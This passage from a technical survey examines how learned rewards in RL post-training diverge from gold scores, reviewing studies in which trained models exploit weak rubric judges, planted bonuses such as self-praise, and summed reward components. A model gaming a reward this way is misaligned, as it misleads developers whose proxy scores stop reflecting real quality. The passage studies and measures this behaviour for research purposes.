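Early data cannot separate the total gain from C_mid, because doubling the gain and multiplying C_mid by 2^(1/B) leaves the early part of the curve almost unchanged. Shen and colleagues had this problem even with a pass-or-fail reward. Some fits by Cheng and colleagues stopped at the upper limit of A = 1.0, which at least has a meaning. With a raw reward, the user sets the search's upper limit arbitrarily. Gao and colleagues, who tried other formulas, could not fit their proxy scores satisfactorily either.

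Asymptotes also cannot be compared across reward models without normalisation. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues note that even adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. On a fixed set of prompts, these constants only move the curve up or down, but they distort the result of a nonlinear transformation of the reward unless developers first subtract a reference score for each prompt.

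Gao and colleagues centred every reward model's scores and rescaled the proxies so that their predicted preferences matched the gold model's as closely as possible. A one-point lead then means about the same odds of winning on every proxy, though each proxy still has its own errors. Elo ratings also depend on the pool of competitors. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the same combination of judge and story-writing model peaked at 961 in one pool and at 1,488 in another.

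The fit also depends on the unit of compute. Multiplying compute by a constant changes only C_mid, but switching between GPU-hours and steps also changes B, because the two are not proportional. For the AIME 2024 scores in the table above, Cheng and colleagues got B = 1.56 using GPU-hours and 2.55 using steps, with almost the same A.

### Keeping the reward model fixed

Khatri and colleagues assume a fixed model and fixed training data. A fit with a learned reward also needs a fixed reward model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that if the Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent the preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward model depends on which responses it was fitted to.

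For example, suppose labellers prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each 90% of the time. If the model being trained writes mostly Y, most comparisons of different responses involve Y, and the fitted scores are about 2.2 for X, 0 for Y and −2.2 for Z. If it later writes mostly Z, refitting gives about 2.2 for Y, 0 for Z and −2.2 for X. X has gone from the highest score to the lowest, although the labellers' preferences haven't changed.

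A curve that continues across such a refit joins scores on two different scales. The same problem arises when developers edit the rubric or the judge's instructions, or when a company updates the model behind a commercial judge. Yang and colleagues' main method rewards a random subset of the criteria at each step, but they avoid the problem by always using the full rubric for evaluation.

### A ceiling that comes from the data

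In one sense there is a real ceiling, because the bound that Aouad and colleagues derived from the amount of preference data holds for every loss function, batch size and type of reward model. A better recipe can come closer to this bound, but only more or better preference data can raise it. On maths problems, by contrast, Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted asymptote just by changing numerical precision.

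In principle, the bound could rule out a fit. The fitted asymptote in the worked example was 5.11 standard deviations. If pM (the number of comparisons times the share of responses relevant to a given prompt) were 1,000, the bound would be 3.9, so the fit could not be right. A gain of 5.11 would require pM to be at least 230,000. This is a rough check at best, because p is an idealisation and real gold rewards may not be normally distributed.

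### What a fit to the proxy score can still do

A fit to the proxy score can help estimate how long a run could be worth continuing. A recipe makes 95% of its total gain at 19^(1/B) times its midpoint compute. With the ScaleRL values, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542, that is about 11,800 GPU-hours. If a learned reward gave the same curve, running much longer would add little to the proxy score. This estimate is an upper limit on how long a run is worth continuing, since actual quality may peak earlier.

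Fu and colleagues treat the plateau in training reward as a signal to stop. With their bounded reward, the win rate was still high when the training reward began to level off. This signal is convenient because developers already have the reward curve, but it does not hold in general. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the gold score peaked near step 240 while the proxy score kept rising.

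Proxy fits are also useful for some engineering comparisons. If a new set-up produces the same responses and updates with less idle time, it is better whatever the score measures. Forecasts help with monitoring too. If the proxy score starts to climb again after levelling off, somebody should read the responses, because the model may have found a new exploit.

A sudden fall in the proxy score is a good sign that a run has become unstable, because the model is getting worse at what it is being trained to do. A steady score is less reassuring than it would be in maths, because a judge may give marks to an unfinished essay, while a maths response cut off before its answer gets no credit. Late in Yang and colleagues' science run with the standard recipe, every response hit the length limit, yet the average training reward was about 95%. Developers who rely on the proxy curve to detect instability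 should therefore log the truncation rate separately.

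## What do training runs that logged both scores show?

The formula in the last two sections comes from synthetic experiments in 2022 that used older models and an older algorithm. In 2026, several teams logged a second score while training current open models, mostly with GRPO and language models as judges. Yang and colleagues provide the most detailed record.

### Rubric runs in medicine and science

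Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, some on medical prompts and some on science prompts. A weaker judge supplied the training reward, and every 20 steps both it and a stronger judge graded the model's answers to prompts from a different source than the training prompts. The medical evaluation used the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard, which have rubrics written by physicians, and the science evaluation used 368 prompts from the ResearchQA benchmark.

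In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score fell from a peak of 31.2% near step 240 to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points, which left the stronger judge's gold score roughly three-fifths below the weaker judge's proxy score. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell to about 46%.

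The fall in the medical score is small and may be partly noise. If scores vary from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 30 points (an assumed value), an average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1 point. The peak is also the highest of about 30 measurements, so it probably overstates the true score slightly. The fall in the science score is far too large for these effects to explain.

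The training reward did not reflect either fall. Between steps 400 and 600 it averaged 98.0% in medicine and 94.8% in science. Across all model sizes and variants it stayed between about 95% and 98%, except for the smallest model in science, where it was 92% to 93%.

The model can keep changing even with the reward this close to its maximum, because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward within a group. When nearly every response satisfies nearly every criterion, those differences may be mostly the judge's mistakes. This would explain why quality kept falling after the reward levelled off, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

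The two judges' scores diverged for all three model sizes in both subjects. The cheap judge's average for steps 400 to 600 can be calculated by adding the average gap to the stronger judge's average (the gold score). In medicine, the cheap judge's averages were 66%, 70% and 69%, from the smallest model to the largest, while the stronger judge's were 16%, 23% and 28%. In both subjects, the cheap judge scored the 4-billion model slightly higher than the 8-billion one, while the stronger judge scored it much lower.

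Gold scores came only from benchmark prompts, not training prompts. This doesn't explain why the two judges diverged, because both graded the same responses. But quality on the training prompts could have peaked later or fallen less. Yang and colleagues think the damage is greatest on unfamiliar prompts. If they are right, a developer who deploys a model on prompts like those in training might see a milder decline.

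### Where the extra credit came from

The weaker judge almost never rejected a criterion that the stronger judge accepted (at most 3.1% of criteria). Noise alone would have produced disagreements in both directions. Late in training, the model's responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure without adding much content.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues describe the judge's mistakes more closely. They also trained on medicine and science, but used a panel of three frontier models from different families as the gold standard, so that the result would not depend on one model's quirks. Training against a weak judge greatly raised the proxy score, but the gains did not carry over to the panel's scores, and the exploitation grew as training went on.

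The weak judge kept making the same few mistakes. It gave full credit to responses that met only part of a compound criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted material that was only loosely on topic. For example, such a judge might credit a reply that mentions only rest when the criterion is "advises rest and fluids".

Stronger judges made fewer of these mistakes, but the gains were still concentrated in completeness and in criteria that can be met by including something. Factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality declined. A rubric that lists twenty items to mention, but has no criteria for brevity or false statements, rewards a long answer that mentions all twenty.

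This matters for the runs of Yang and colleagues because their stronger judge also scores responses against a rubric. If that rubric has gaps too, the gold score can overstate quality, and the true decline may have begun before step 240. The two studies are also not fully independent, since both come from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and share an author.

### Same training reward, different quality

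Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy called Rubric Dropout. At each step, it removes a random share of the criteria from every prompt's rubric, always keeping at least three, and scores all 16 responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. A stock opening summary then earns credit on some steps but not others.

On average, removing criteria at random changes only the scale of the advantages, which GRPO's normalisation removes. But it also adds noise, and more to some responses' scores than to others. Suppose one response beats its group on a single criterion worth 5 points, and another beats it on five criteria worth 1 point each. Both lead by 5 under the full rubric, and by 2.5 on average when half of the criteria are removed at random. But the lead that rests on one criterion is either 5 or 0, while the lead spread over five is usually 2 or 3. Noisy signals slow learning, so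 the model should pick up single-criterion tricks more slowly than broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

The table gives their results as percentages. Each cell lists the run without dropout, then the runs with about 30% and 50% dropout.

| Model and subject | Best gold score | Gold score, steps 400–600 | Training reward, steps 400–600 |
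|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 / 30.9 / 31.5 | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 98.0 / 97.8 / 97.6 |
| 4B, medicine | 27.9 / 28.0 / 28.8 | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 96.9 / 97.1 / 96.8 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 / 20.1 / 19.8 | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 97.2 / 97.0 / 96.6 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 / 69.4 / 69.8 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 | 94.8 / 96.3 / 95.7 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 / 62.6 / 63.4 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 | 96.2 / 96.7 / 96.8 |
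| 1.7B, science | 50.3 / 53.6 / 52.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 | 92.7 / 92.5 / 92.2 |

The variants within a row differ mainly after the gold score peaks. Their training rewards differ by at most 1.5 points and their best gold scores mostly by 1 or 2, but their late gold scores differ by up to 7. In science with the largest model, dropout reduced the gold score's decline from its peak but did not prevent it. The score fell 21.5 points without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%.

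More variants of the medical run with the largest model followed the same pattern. Runs with dropout rates from 20% to 50% ended level with the baseline or above it, and the run with 60% ended half a point below. POW3R does roughly the opposite of dropout, giving extra weight to the criteria on which responses to the same prompt differ most. Its late gold score was 27.0%, the lowest of the seven recipes. Yet each recipe's best gold score was between 30.6% and 31.5%.

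To check whether dropout had only delayed the decline, Yang and colleagues extended the baseline and the 50% run from about 1.3 passes through the training data to two. The difference persisted in both subjects. The dropout models' outputs also stayed more varied late in training.

The main weakness is that each condition had only one run, so a difference of 1 or 2 points in medicine could be chance. But dropout had the higher late gold score in 11 of the table's 12 comparisons and tied in the other, and the gaps of 5 to 7 points in science would be surprising from chance alone. The comparisons share baselines, though, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests.

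### Planting the flaw

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to prove that a particular one caused a decline. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a single habit to reward in each run: certain words, a certain layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following dataset and on a health dataset. Each response with the habit got a bonus of 0.5, so the gap between the average proxy and gold scores was exactly 0.5 times the share of responses that showed the habit.

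In six of the eight runs, the model learned the behaviour that earned the bonus, and the proxy score kept rising while the score without the bonus fell or levelled off. In the other two (blessings in instruction following and layout in health), the model never learned the behaviour. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that it was too rare in those settings for the model to discover it in time.

Exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In instruction following, it began at step 116 for the rewarded words, 301 for layout and 478 for self-praise. It tended to begin later when the habit rarely accompanied good answers early in training. Exploitation was counted as starting once both the score gap and the share of high-scoring responses with the habit had passed a threshold. Other reasonable thresholds move the layout run's start to as late as step 443.

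In five of the six runs, the habit became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of exploitation beginning. The exception was layout, which was hard for the model to produce. When told to use the rewarded layout, it did so only 66% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for the other habits.

The self-praise run is the most worrying for someone fitting curves. A fit to its first 400 steps would have described a model learning to follow instructions, and nothing in those steps would have indicated that a second source of reward would become available later.

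Benchmark results confirm the damage. On the health benchmark, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the ordinary judge. With the self-praise bonus it scored 36.1, below where it started. With the bonuses for words and blessings it scored 44.4 and 43.2, so training still helped, but much less than with the ordinary judge. On an instruction-following benchmark, the untrained model scored 31.7, and the three models that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

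A developer who used Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, as the gold score would have seen no problem. The benchmark uses a language model to compare answers in pairs, and the self-praising model from the instruction-following runs scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the model trained without a bonus. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the evaluator shares some of the planted preferences.

The bonus in these experiments was large and its trigger simple. Real biases are probably weaker and more diffuse, so the onset steps can't be used to predict when an ordinary judge's flaws would appear. The experiments do establish cause and effect, because the runs with and without a bonus differ only in the bonus.

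### Runs in which the proxy score fell too

In the runs described so far, the proxy score rose or stayed high. In some other runs with learned rewards, it collapses too, and then the sigmoid doesn't fit even the score that training optimises.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. They made five passes over 321 training prompts in 50 steps and spent about $12 on judging. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass to 0.825 in the third, then fell to 0.793 in the fourth and 0.698 in the fifth. The average score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, then fell to 0.629 by step 45. A sigmoid fitted to the training scores from the first three passes would have put their ceiling at 0.825 or higher.

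Instability seems a likelier cause than memorisation of the training prompts, which would have kept the training score high. The logged KL divergence stayed below 0.003 throughout, so it was no use as a warning, though the outputs did become less varied in the later passes.

This run has gold scores at only two points, the starting model and step 25, where an independent judge, GPT-5.4-mini, graded new responses. The gain was 0.023 under this judge, compared with 0.039 under the training judge. With 81 prompts, a gain of 0.023 is not distinguishable from zero. The number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30 under the training judge, but only from 25 to 26 under the independent judge. Some of the improvement at the best checkpoint may therefore be specific to the training judge's scoring.

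The other collapse is in *When Rubrics Fail*, where Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained a model for virtual try-on, which edits a photo so that the person in it wears a garment from another picture. In one run, GPT-5-mini wrote a rubric for each pair of pictures and scored the results against it. The rubric reward peaked near step 40 and ended 0.160 below its starting level. GPT-5-mini marked 11% of rubric items as failed at the start, 3% at the peak and 19% at the end.

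While the reward fell, GPT-5's weighted count of visible errors rose from 5.06 per image at step 40 to between 5.5 and 5.6 at step 60. This suggests that the reward fell because the images were getting worse. Ikezogwo and colleagues instead conclude that the judge had become inconsistent and was giving different verdicts on images of similar quality. The proxy and gold scores worsened together, so a developer watching the reward would have known to stop.

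They contrast this run with one that used their own error-counting reward, whose curve rises smoothly. But their method rescales each reward around the median of its group of images, which removes most of the information about whether images are improving overall. Before rescaling, the scores for all five aspects of quality peaked near step 40, and the outside error count also worsened after that. Anyone fitting a curve to a logged reward should first check that the software has not already normalised it.

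Collapses like these are not unique to learned rewards. Many of the maths recipes that Khatri and colleagues tested also broke down when run for long enough. These two runs are evidence about unstable training more than about overoptimization, in which the proxy score still rises.

### When a program computes the reward

A program can also compute the reward on tasks that have no single right answer. *ViCo* (Duan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter vision model to write code that reproduces a chart from a picture of it. The reward compares the text, layout, style and colour of the new chart with those of the original. Text matching pairs up the labels in the two charts and measures how far each pair differs in spelling and position. Some of the tools behind the reward are neural networks, such as the one that reads the labels, but no model rates the chart's quality.

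With this reward, the training score and a separate evaluation score rose together and settled at a high level. Duan and colleagues then replaced the reward with the verdict of an 8-billion-parameter vision model, keeping the task and training method the same. The training score quickly rose almost to its maximum, while the evaluation score stayed low and flat.

By the end of RL, training against the judge had undone part of what the model learned from examples. On a benchmark called ChartMimic, the model scored 77.1 before RL, 81.5 after RL with the program and 72.3 after RL with the judge. On a harder benchmark, the corresponding scores were 3.2, 3.4 and 2.8.

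The difference may be due to using a program or to using a more accurate reward. Duan and colleagues measured how well each score's ranking of 200 charts agreed with people's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Score | Simple charts | Complex charts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison program | 0.724 | 0.458 |
| GPT-4o | 0.712 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, the judge used as reward | 0.425 | 0.184 |

The program was much more accurate than the judge it beat, but on simple charts it was hardly better than GPT-4o. No run was trained against GPT-4o, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. On complex charts, all three agree poorly with people, and the benchmark scores come from models like GPT-4o, so the evidence that quality kept rising is weaker there.

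Using a program to compute the reward doesn't guarantee that it is safe either. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching a document collection. Code computed the whole reward, which was mainly F1, a measure of word overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The agent also gained points if its answer used words from the retrieved passages, and lost points for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

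Average exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from about 26.8% at step 500 to about 19.9% at step 1,000, although the training score had risen to around 0.50. The agent was making about one search per question and scoring well on its use of sources. It could earn those points even with a wrong answer, because the reward was the sum of separate scores. Near step 1,300, responses grew uncontrollably long and the run collapsed. Doubling the length limit did not prevent another collapse.

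Verma fixed the reward by multiplying the behaviour points by a factor that depends on F1. The factor is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer, so the agent no longer earns behaviour points when its answer is completely wrong. Every part of the original reward was checkable, but the total was not a good measure of what Verma wanted.

The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. Early in this project, checkpoint selection relied on about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of error of 16 points on each. Two later evaluations of the project's best model, with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not resolved this 7.7-point discrepancy, which is larger than the reported 6.9-point fall from 26.8% to 19.9%. The case is therefore more useful as an example of how a programmed reward can go wrong than as a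 measurement of the fall.

Verifiable and learned rewards therefore differ only in degree, according to how easily a response can score well without being good. A maths checker leaves few ways to do that, and the chart program leaves somewhat more. Verma's reward, which summed separate parts, left an obvious one, and a cheap judge with a generic rubric leaves many.

### What set the chart run apart

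The chart experiment is the only one here in which a run with a real, unmodified reward kept improving by an outside measure. A comparison run with the same task and starting model, but with a judge in place of the program, diverged, so the reward must account for the difference. The program agreed better with people than the judge did, and unlike the judge, it compared each attempt with a specific target. A stock layout that gets a high score from a judge on every prompt gets a low one from a program that checks whether a particular chart's labels are in the right places.

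Mahmoud and colleagues found less exploitation with stronger judges, so accuracy helps. But it was not enough to prevent exploitation in their runs, where the rubric itself had gaps. A target closes many such gaps, because anything missing or added makes the match worse. This may matter more than the judge's accuracy, though nobody has yet tested it by training against an accurate judge with and without a target.

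Some other explanations fit the evidence less well. Model size does not explain which runs diverged, because models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters did. The search agent shows that using a program is not sufficient. The subject matters, but nobody has explained why. With the same judges and training method, the largest model's gold score fell about 3 points in medicine and more than 21 in science.

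The chart run may also have stopped before the model found a flaw. In two of the runs with planted habits, the model never found the bonus that was there, and the logs would have looked as healthy as those of a run with a sound reward. In another run, the model didn't exploit the bonus for 477 steps. So a few hundred steps without divergence are weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise for longer.

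## Can the fits still rank training recipes?

When a program checks the answers, Khatri and colleagues can rank recipes by fitted asymptote and then by efficiency, because a stable run keeps improving towards its ceiling. With a learned reward, the gold score can peak and then fall, so the better recipe could be the one with the higher gold score at a fixed budget, the one with the higher peak, or the one that needs less compute to reach its peak.

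Which meaning matters depends on whether the developer can use a trusted score to decide when to stop a run. A developer who grades saved checkpoints with a strong judge can keep the best one, so the height of the peak matters more than the compute needed to reach it. If the budget runs out before the peak, the gold score at that point matters instead.

A developer without a trusted score has to fix the length of the run in advance, or stop when the proxy score levels off. The gold score at that point then matters more than the peak. Rubric Dropout, the remedy that Yang and colleagues tested, left the best gold score almost unchanged but usually slowed the later decline, so it mainly helps developers who can't stop at the peak.

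### Two recipes with the same peak

The invented values from the earlier worked example, α = 1 and β = 0.3, show how the three meanings can conflict. Suppose recipe X drifts one unit per unit of compute and recipe Y drifts two. Both follow gold = d(1 − 0.3 ln d), so both peak at 3.09, X at C = 10.3 and Y at C = 5.2.

A developer now fits a sigmoid to each recipe over the same span of drift, from d = 1 to d = 5. The developer measures X at C = 1, 3 and 5, and Y at C = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The two recipes have the same gold scores at these points, so their fits have the same A (5.11) and B (0.89). Y's midpoint is at half the compute of X's, 2.44 against 4.88.

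| Compute C | Gold score, X | Gold score, Y | Fitted curve, X | Fitted curve, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.59 | 3.09 | 2.59 | 3.35 |
| 7 | 2.91 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 3.67 |
| 10 | 3.09 | 2.03 | 3.35 | 3.98 |
| 15 | 2.81 | −0.61 | 3.74 | 4.26 |

Y leads X at every budget on the fitted curves, but in the actual gold scores X overtakes Y just after C = 7, and by C = 15 Y has made the model worse than it was at the start. Y is still the better choice for a developer who can stop at the peak, because it reaches the same quality with half the compute, while X is better for a developer committed to C = 10.

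The ranking of these two recipes depends on the fitting window. Khatri and colleagues fit recipes over the same range of compute rather than the same range of drift. With measurements at C = 1, 3 and 5 for both recipes, this gives an asymptote A of 5.11 for X and 3.46 for Y, although their real peaks are identical. Y's asymptote is lower because its curve has almost reached its peak and flattened by C = 5.

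### When the order survives

The ranking by midpoint is right if the recipes share one curve of gold score against drift and the developer stops each recipe at its peak. The peaks are then equally high, and the recipe with the earlier midpoint also peaks earlier. The fits also have to cover the same range of drift, so the developer needs to record the KL divergence.

In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested something close to the first condition. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes its reward from a model of human preferences. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. In each round, the summarising model wrote between 1 and 64 mini-batches of summaries, then trained on them one after another. With more mini-batches per round, the later updates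 used staler summaries, written by an older version of the model.

After 256 updates with PPO, the runs with staler data had lower gold win rates. But when Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted win rate against drift, all the PPO runs lay on roughly the same curve, and stale data only slowed movement along it. Fresh data therefore resembles recipe Y, and stale data resembles recipe X. In a long enough run, the fresh-data recipe should also pass its peak first, though these short runs did not test that.

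Changing the loss, however, put the model on a different curve of win rate against drift. Online DPO has the model write two responses, ranks them with the reward model and applies the DPO loss. With slightly stale data, it reached a higher win rate than PPO at a smaller drift. When two recipes follow different curves, an early midpoint doesn't show which one has the higher peak.

### Filters built for right-or-wrong scores

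Several choices in ScaleRL assume that an answer is either right or wrong. For example, it removes prompts that the model solves at least 90% of the time. On maths, the model has little left to learn from such prompts. But an average rubric score above 0.9 may instead mean that the model has learned to write answers that the judge overrates.

The filter could also remove nearly all the prompts. Late in Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training reward averaged 98%, an average shortfall of 2 points. At most a fifth of the prompts can then fall short by 10 points or more, so a cutoff at 0.9 would have removed at least four-fifths of them. This would have worked like early stopping, which might have helped. A cutoff of 0.9 is meaningless for a raw reward-model score because such scores have no fixed scale.

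There is some evidence for dropping high-scoring prompts, but for another reason. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no improvement from adding five million new prompts to an original set of one million. The reward model compared each response with a reference response, and a score of 0.5 meant the two were equally good. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, but when the researchers read the responses, many were worse than the reference. Exploitation of the reward model was also more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

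They then kept only the lowest-scoring 10% of the new prompts, after adjusting for differences between subjects. Up to step 2,000, this recipe did about as well as training on the original prompts alone. After that, the original recipe levelled off while the new one kept improving until step 4,000, so even a comparison of test scores at step 2,000 would have shown little difference between them. Adding 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse.

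Another filter in ScaleRL drops groups whose responses all got the same score. Such groups are common with pass-or-fail rewards. If the model solves a problem 90% of the time, all 16 responses are right in 19% of groups. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so the filter would remove almost nothing. Groups of equally good responses would stay in training, with tiny score differences that come mostly from the reward model's errors.

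### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO magnifies those tiny differences when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division hardly mattered in the maths experiments, but there is direct evidence that it matters with learned rewards.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why, treating each score as true quality plus noise. As an invented example, suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. If true quality varies within a group with a standard deviation of 0.20, noise accounts for 6% of the variance in scores. If the responses later become so alike that the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.02, noise accounts for 86%. GRPO divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its scores, so the group that is mostly noise affects the model's update as much as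 the other. Without the division, its advantages would be about a quarter as large as the other group's.

*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for noisy rewards. The smallest possible error in a prompt's contribution to the update is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards.

Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a Bradley-Terry reward model, with and without the division. Removing it raised the model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative-writing score on Arena-Hard from 61.1 to 68.1. They repeated the comparison with two training methods that also reward varied responses. This change improved the AlpacaEval result with both methods and the creative-writing score with one. Removing the division made little difference on maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

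All of these chat scores come from another language model acting as judge, so they could share some of the reward model's preferences. *AlphaBet* (2026) instead trains a model to forecast events, and a program computes the reward from what happened, using scoring rules that give honest probabilities the highest average score. Dividing by the group's spread still made the probabilities progressively worse, mainly by making them too extreme, while the model picked the right outcome about as often. The problem therefore can't come only from a judge's errors, and graded scores seem to be enough to cause it.

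*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which agents rarely succeed at long tasks and get small additional rewards along the way. When every attempt in a group fails, the attempts' rewards differ only because of these small additions, and the division magnifies the differences. In these runs, the division alone determined whether training was catastrophic or harmless.

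ScaleRL divides by the spread of the whole batch, which should be safer because a group with a small spread keeps its small weight relative to the others. But if scores on every prompt bunch together late in training, dividing by the batch's spread would magnify the noise too. This is inferred from the formula, and the experiments above don't test it.

### Length control

As an alternative to ScaleRL's interruptions, Khatri and colleagues tried lowering the reward for correct responses that were too long, but this did not improve performance on maths. A learned reward doesn't mark responses as correct, so the penalty can't be applied in the same way. Judges and reward models also often give higher scores to longer answers, so length itself affects the reward.

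A length penalty can easily reverse a small difference in quality. Suppose a long response scores 0.82 and a short one 0.80. A penalty of 0.03 on the long response lowers its score to 0.79, and the update now pushes the model away from the better answer. If the scores were 1 and 0, the same penalty would change almost nothing.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often length control flips the sign of a response's advantage. They applied one existing method to stored responses, first with the original graded scores and then with the same scores converted to pass or fail. The sign flipped for 11.7% of responses with graded scores and 0.3% with pass-or-fail scores. The rate was highest, at 18.6%, when a judge had scored the responses against a rubric.

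They then trained two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-4.7-Flash, with length control strong enough to shorten responses by about 30%. Two existing methods kept only 68% to 76% of the improvement from training without length control. Their own method kept 98% to 102%. It calculates advantages from quality alone, then gives a bonus to shorter responses whose advantage is already positive. Preventing the sign flips in one of the older methods raised its share from 76% to 80–87%, so the flips explain only part of the loss.

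If the judge overrates length, good length control lowers the proxy score even when true quality stays the same, so any ranking based on fits to that score would penalize it. The maths experiments didn't have this problem because a checker gives no credit for extra words.

### Losses, KL terms and numerical precision

There is less evidence on loss functions. Khatri and colleagues found that DAPO's loss is sensitive to its upper clipping threshold, which limits how far an update can raise a token's probability. Raising the threshold first increased the fitted asymptote, then lowered it. Their preferred loss, CISPO, was much less sensitive to its own threshold.

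With a learned reward, clipping may also limit overoptimization. Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. A loss that clips less might therefore allow more overoptimization. This is a guess, because CISPO and DAPO's loss do not seem to have been compared in runs with a learned reward and a logged gold score. Still, such choices probably affect more than speed, since *SimHack* (2026) finds that several parts of the recipe affect when reward hacking begins.

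Faster training set-ups are easier to judge. Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot while still generating new responses, as ScaleRL does. The run was about 40% faster than ordinary training and matched its final quality, as measured by GPT-4. Such a comparison is fair if both set-ups have reached the same point on the gold curve.

ScaleRL has no KL term. Leaving it out can destabilize training even when answers are checkable. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports runs with stale data that were stable under two ways of adding a KL penalty and unstable without one. With a learned reward, two recipes with the same penalty coefficient can stop at very different points on the gold curve, so comparing them at equal drift, or tuning the coefficient for each, would be fairer.

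Numerical precision is the choice most likely to carry over to a learned reward. ScaleRL's fix reduces a mismatch between generation and training that does not depend on where the reward comes from, so a developer could adopt the fix without a new ranking experiment. But if more accurate updates also move the model faster, the gold score will peak sooner, and a run of fixed length could end with a lower one. This choice, too, seems not to have been tested directly with a learned reward.

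### Comparisons of whole RLHF recipes

Before anyone fitted sigmoids to RL runs, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) tested in *Does RLHF Scale?* whether more compute improves results when the reward is learned. They trained more than 20 models, with 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters, on maths, code and chat. The models are old, but the design is useful because a reward model scored even the maths and code responses, so benchmarks with known answers could serve as a gold score.

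The training reward rose steadily over more than 200,000 prompts, but scores on most of the reasoning benchmarks improved quickly at first and then barely moved. With a fixed reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average gain on reasoning tasks shrank from 4.4% for the smallest trained model to 1.9% for the largest. Ranking recipes on a small model may therefore be a poor guide to how they rank on a large one trained against the same reward model.

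Hou and colleagues also compared PPO with GRPO, using two reward models and either 4 or 16 responses per prompt. The two algorithms' average scores over five benchmarks never differed by more than 0.3 points, but GRPO drifted much further from the starting model and wrote longer responses. Because they reached about the same quality at different amounts of drift, they did not share a curve, and the midpoint rule from the two-recipe example would not apply to them.

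The number of responses per prompt gives a clearer case of a misleading proxy score. Training reward climbed faster as this number rose from 1 to 16. Reasoning results generally improved too, with smaller gains at the high end. But performance on AlignBench, a chat benchmark, dropped significantly with 16 responses, so ranking the settings by training reward would have led a developer of chat models to a poor choice.

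This may be partly because the batch grew with the number of responses. Larger batches average out a reward model's random errors but not its biases, so they should move the model more efficiently towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches raise the asymptote on maths, but the reward there has little bias to exploit.

Shen, Liu and colleagues worked with larger models, of about 25 and 150 billion parameters, and compared three sources of reward on the smaller one. On tasks scored by programs, test scores improved throughout training. With a generative reward model that compared each response with a correct answer, scores improved until about step 2,800. With a Bradley-Terry model, scores improved until about step 2,100 and then declined. They declined in the same way when the generative model had no correct answer and instead compared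 each response with the best of several samples.

The reward sources scored different kinds of tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. Still, a recipe that trains on a mixture of tasks has no single peak, and changing the share of maths and code prompts could move the peak of the average score even if the peak on each task did not move.

Their final comparison ranked two recipes by peak height. They tested checkpoints every 100 steps up to step 4,000, kept the best one from each recipe and graded these again on a harder test. The new recipe, which used the filtered prompts and trained on code and maths first, beat the old one by 1.2 points on the smaller model and 1.4 on the larger. In a human evaluation of the larger models, it led 67.6 to 64.4. This method needed no curve fitting, but both recipes had to run to 4,000 steps.

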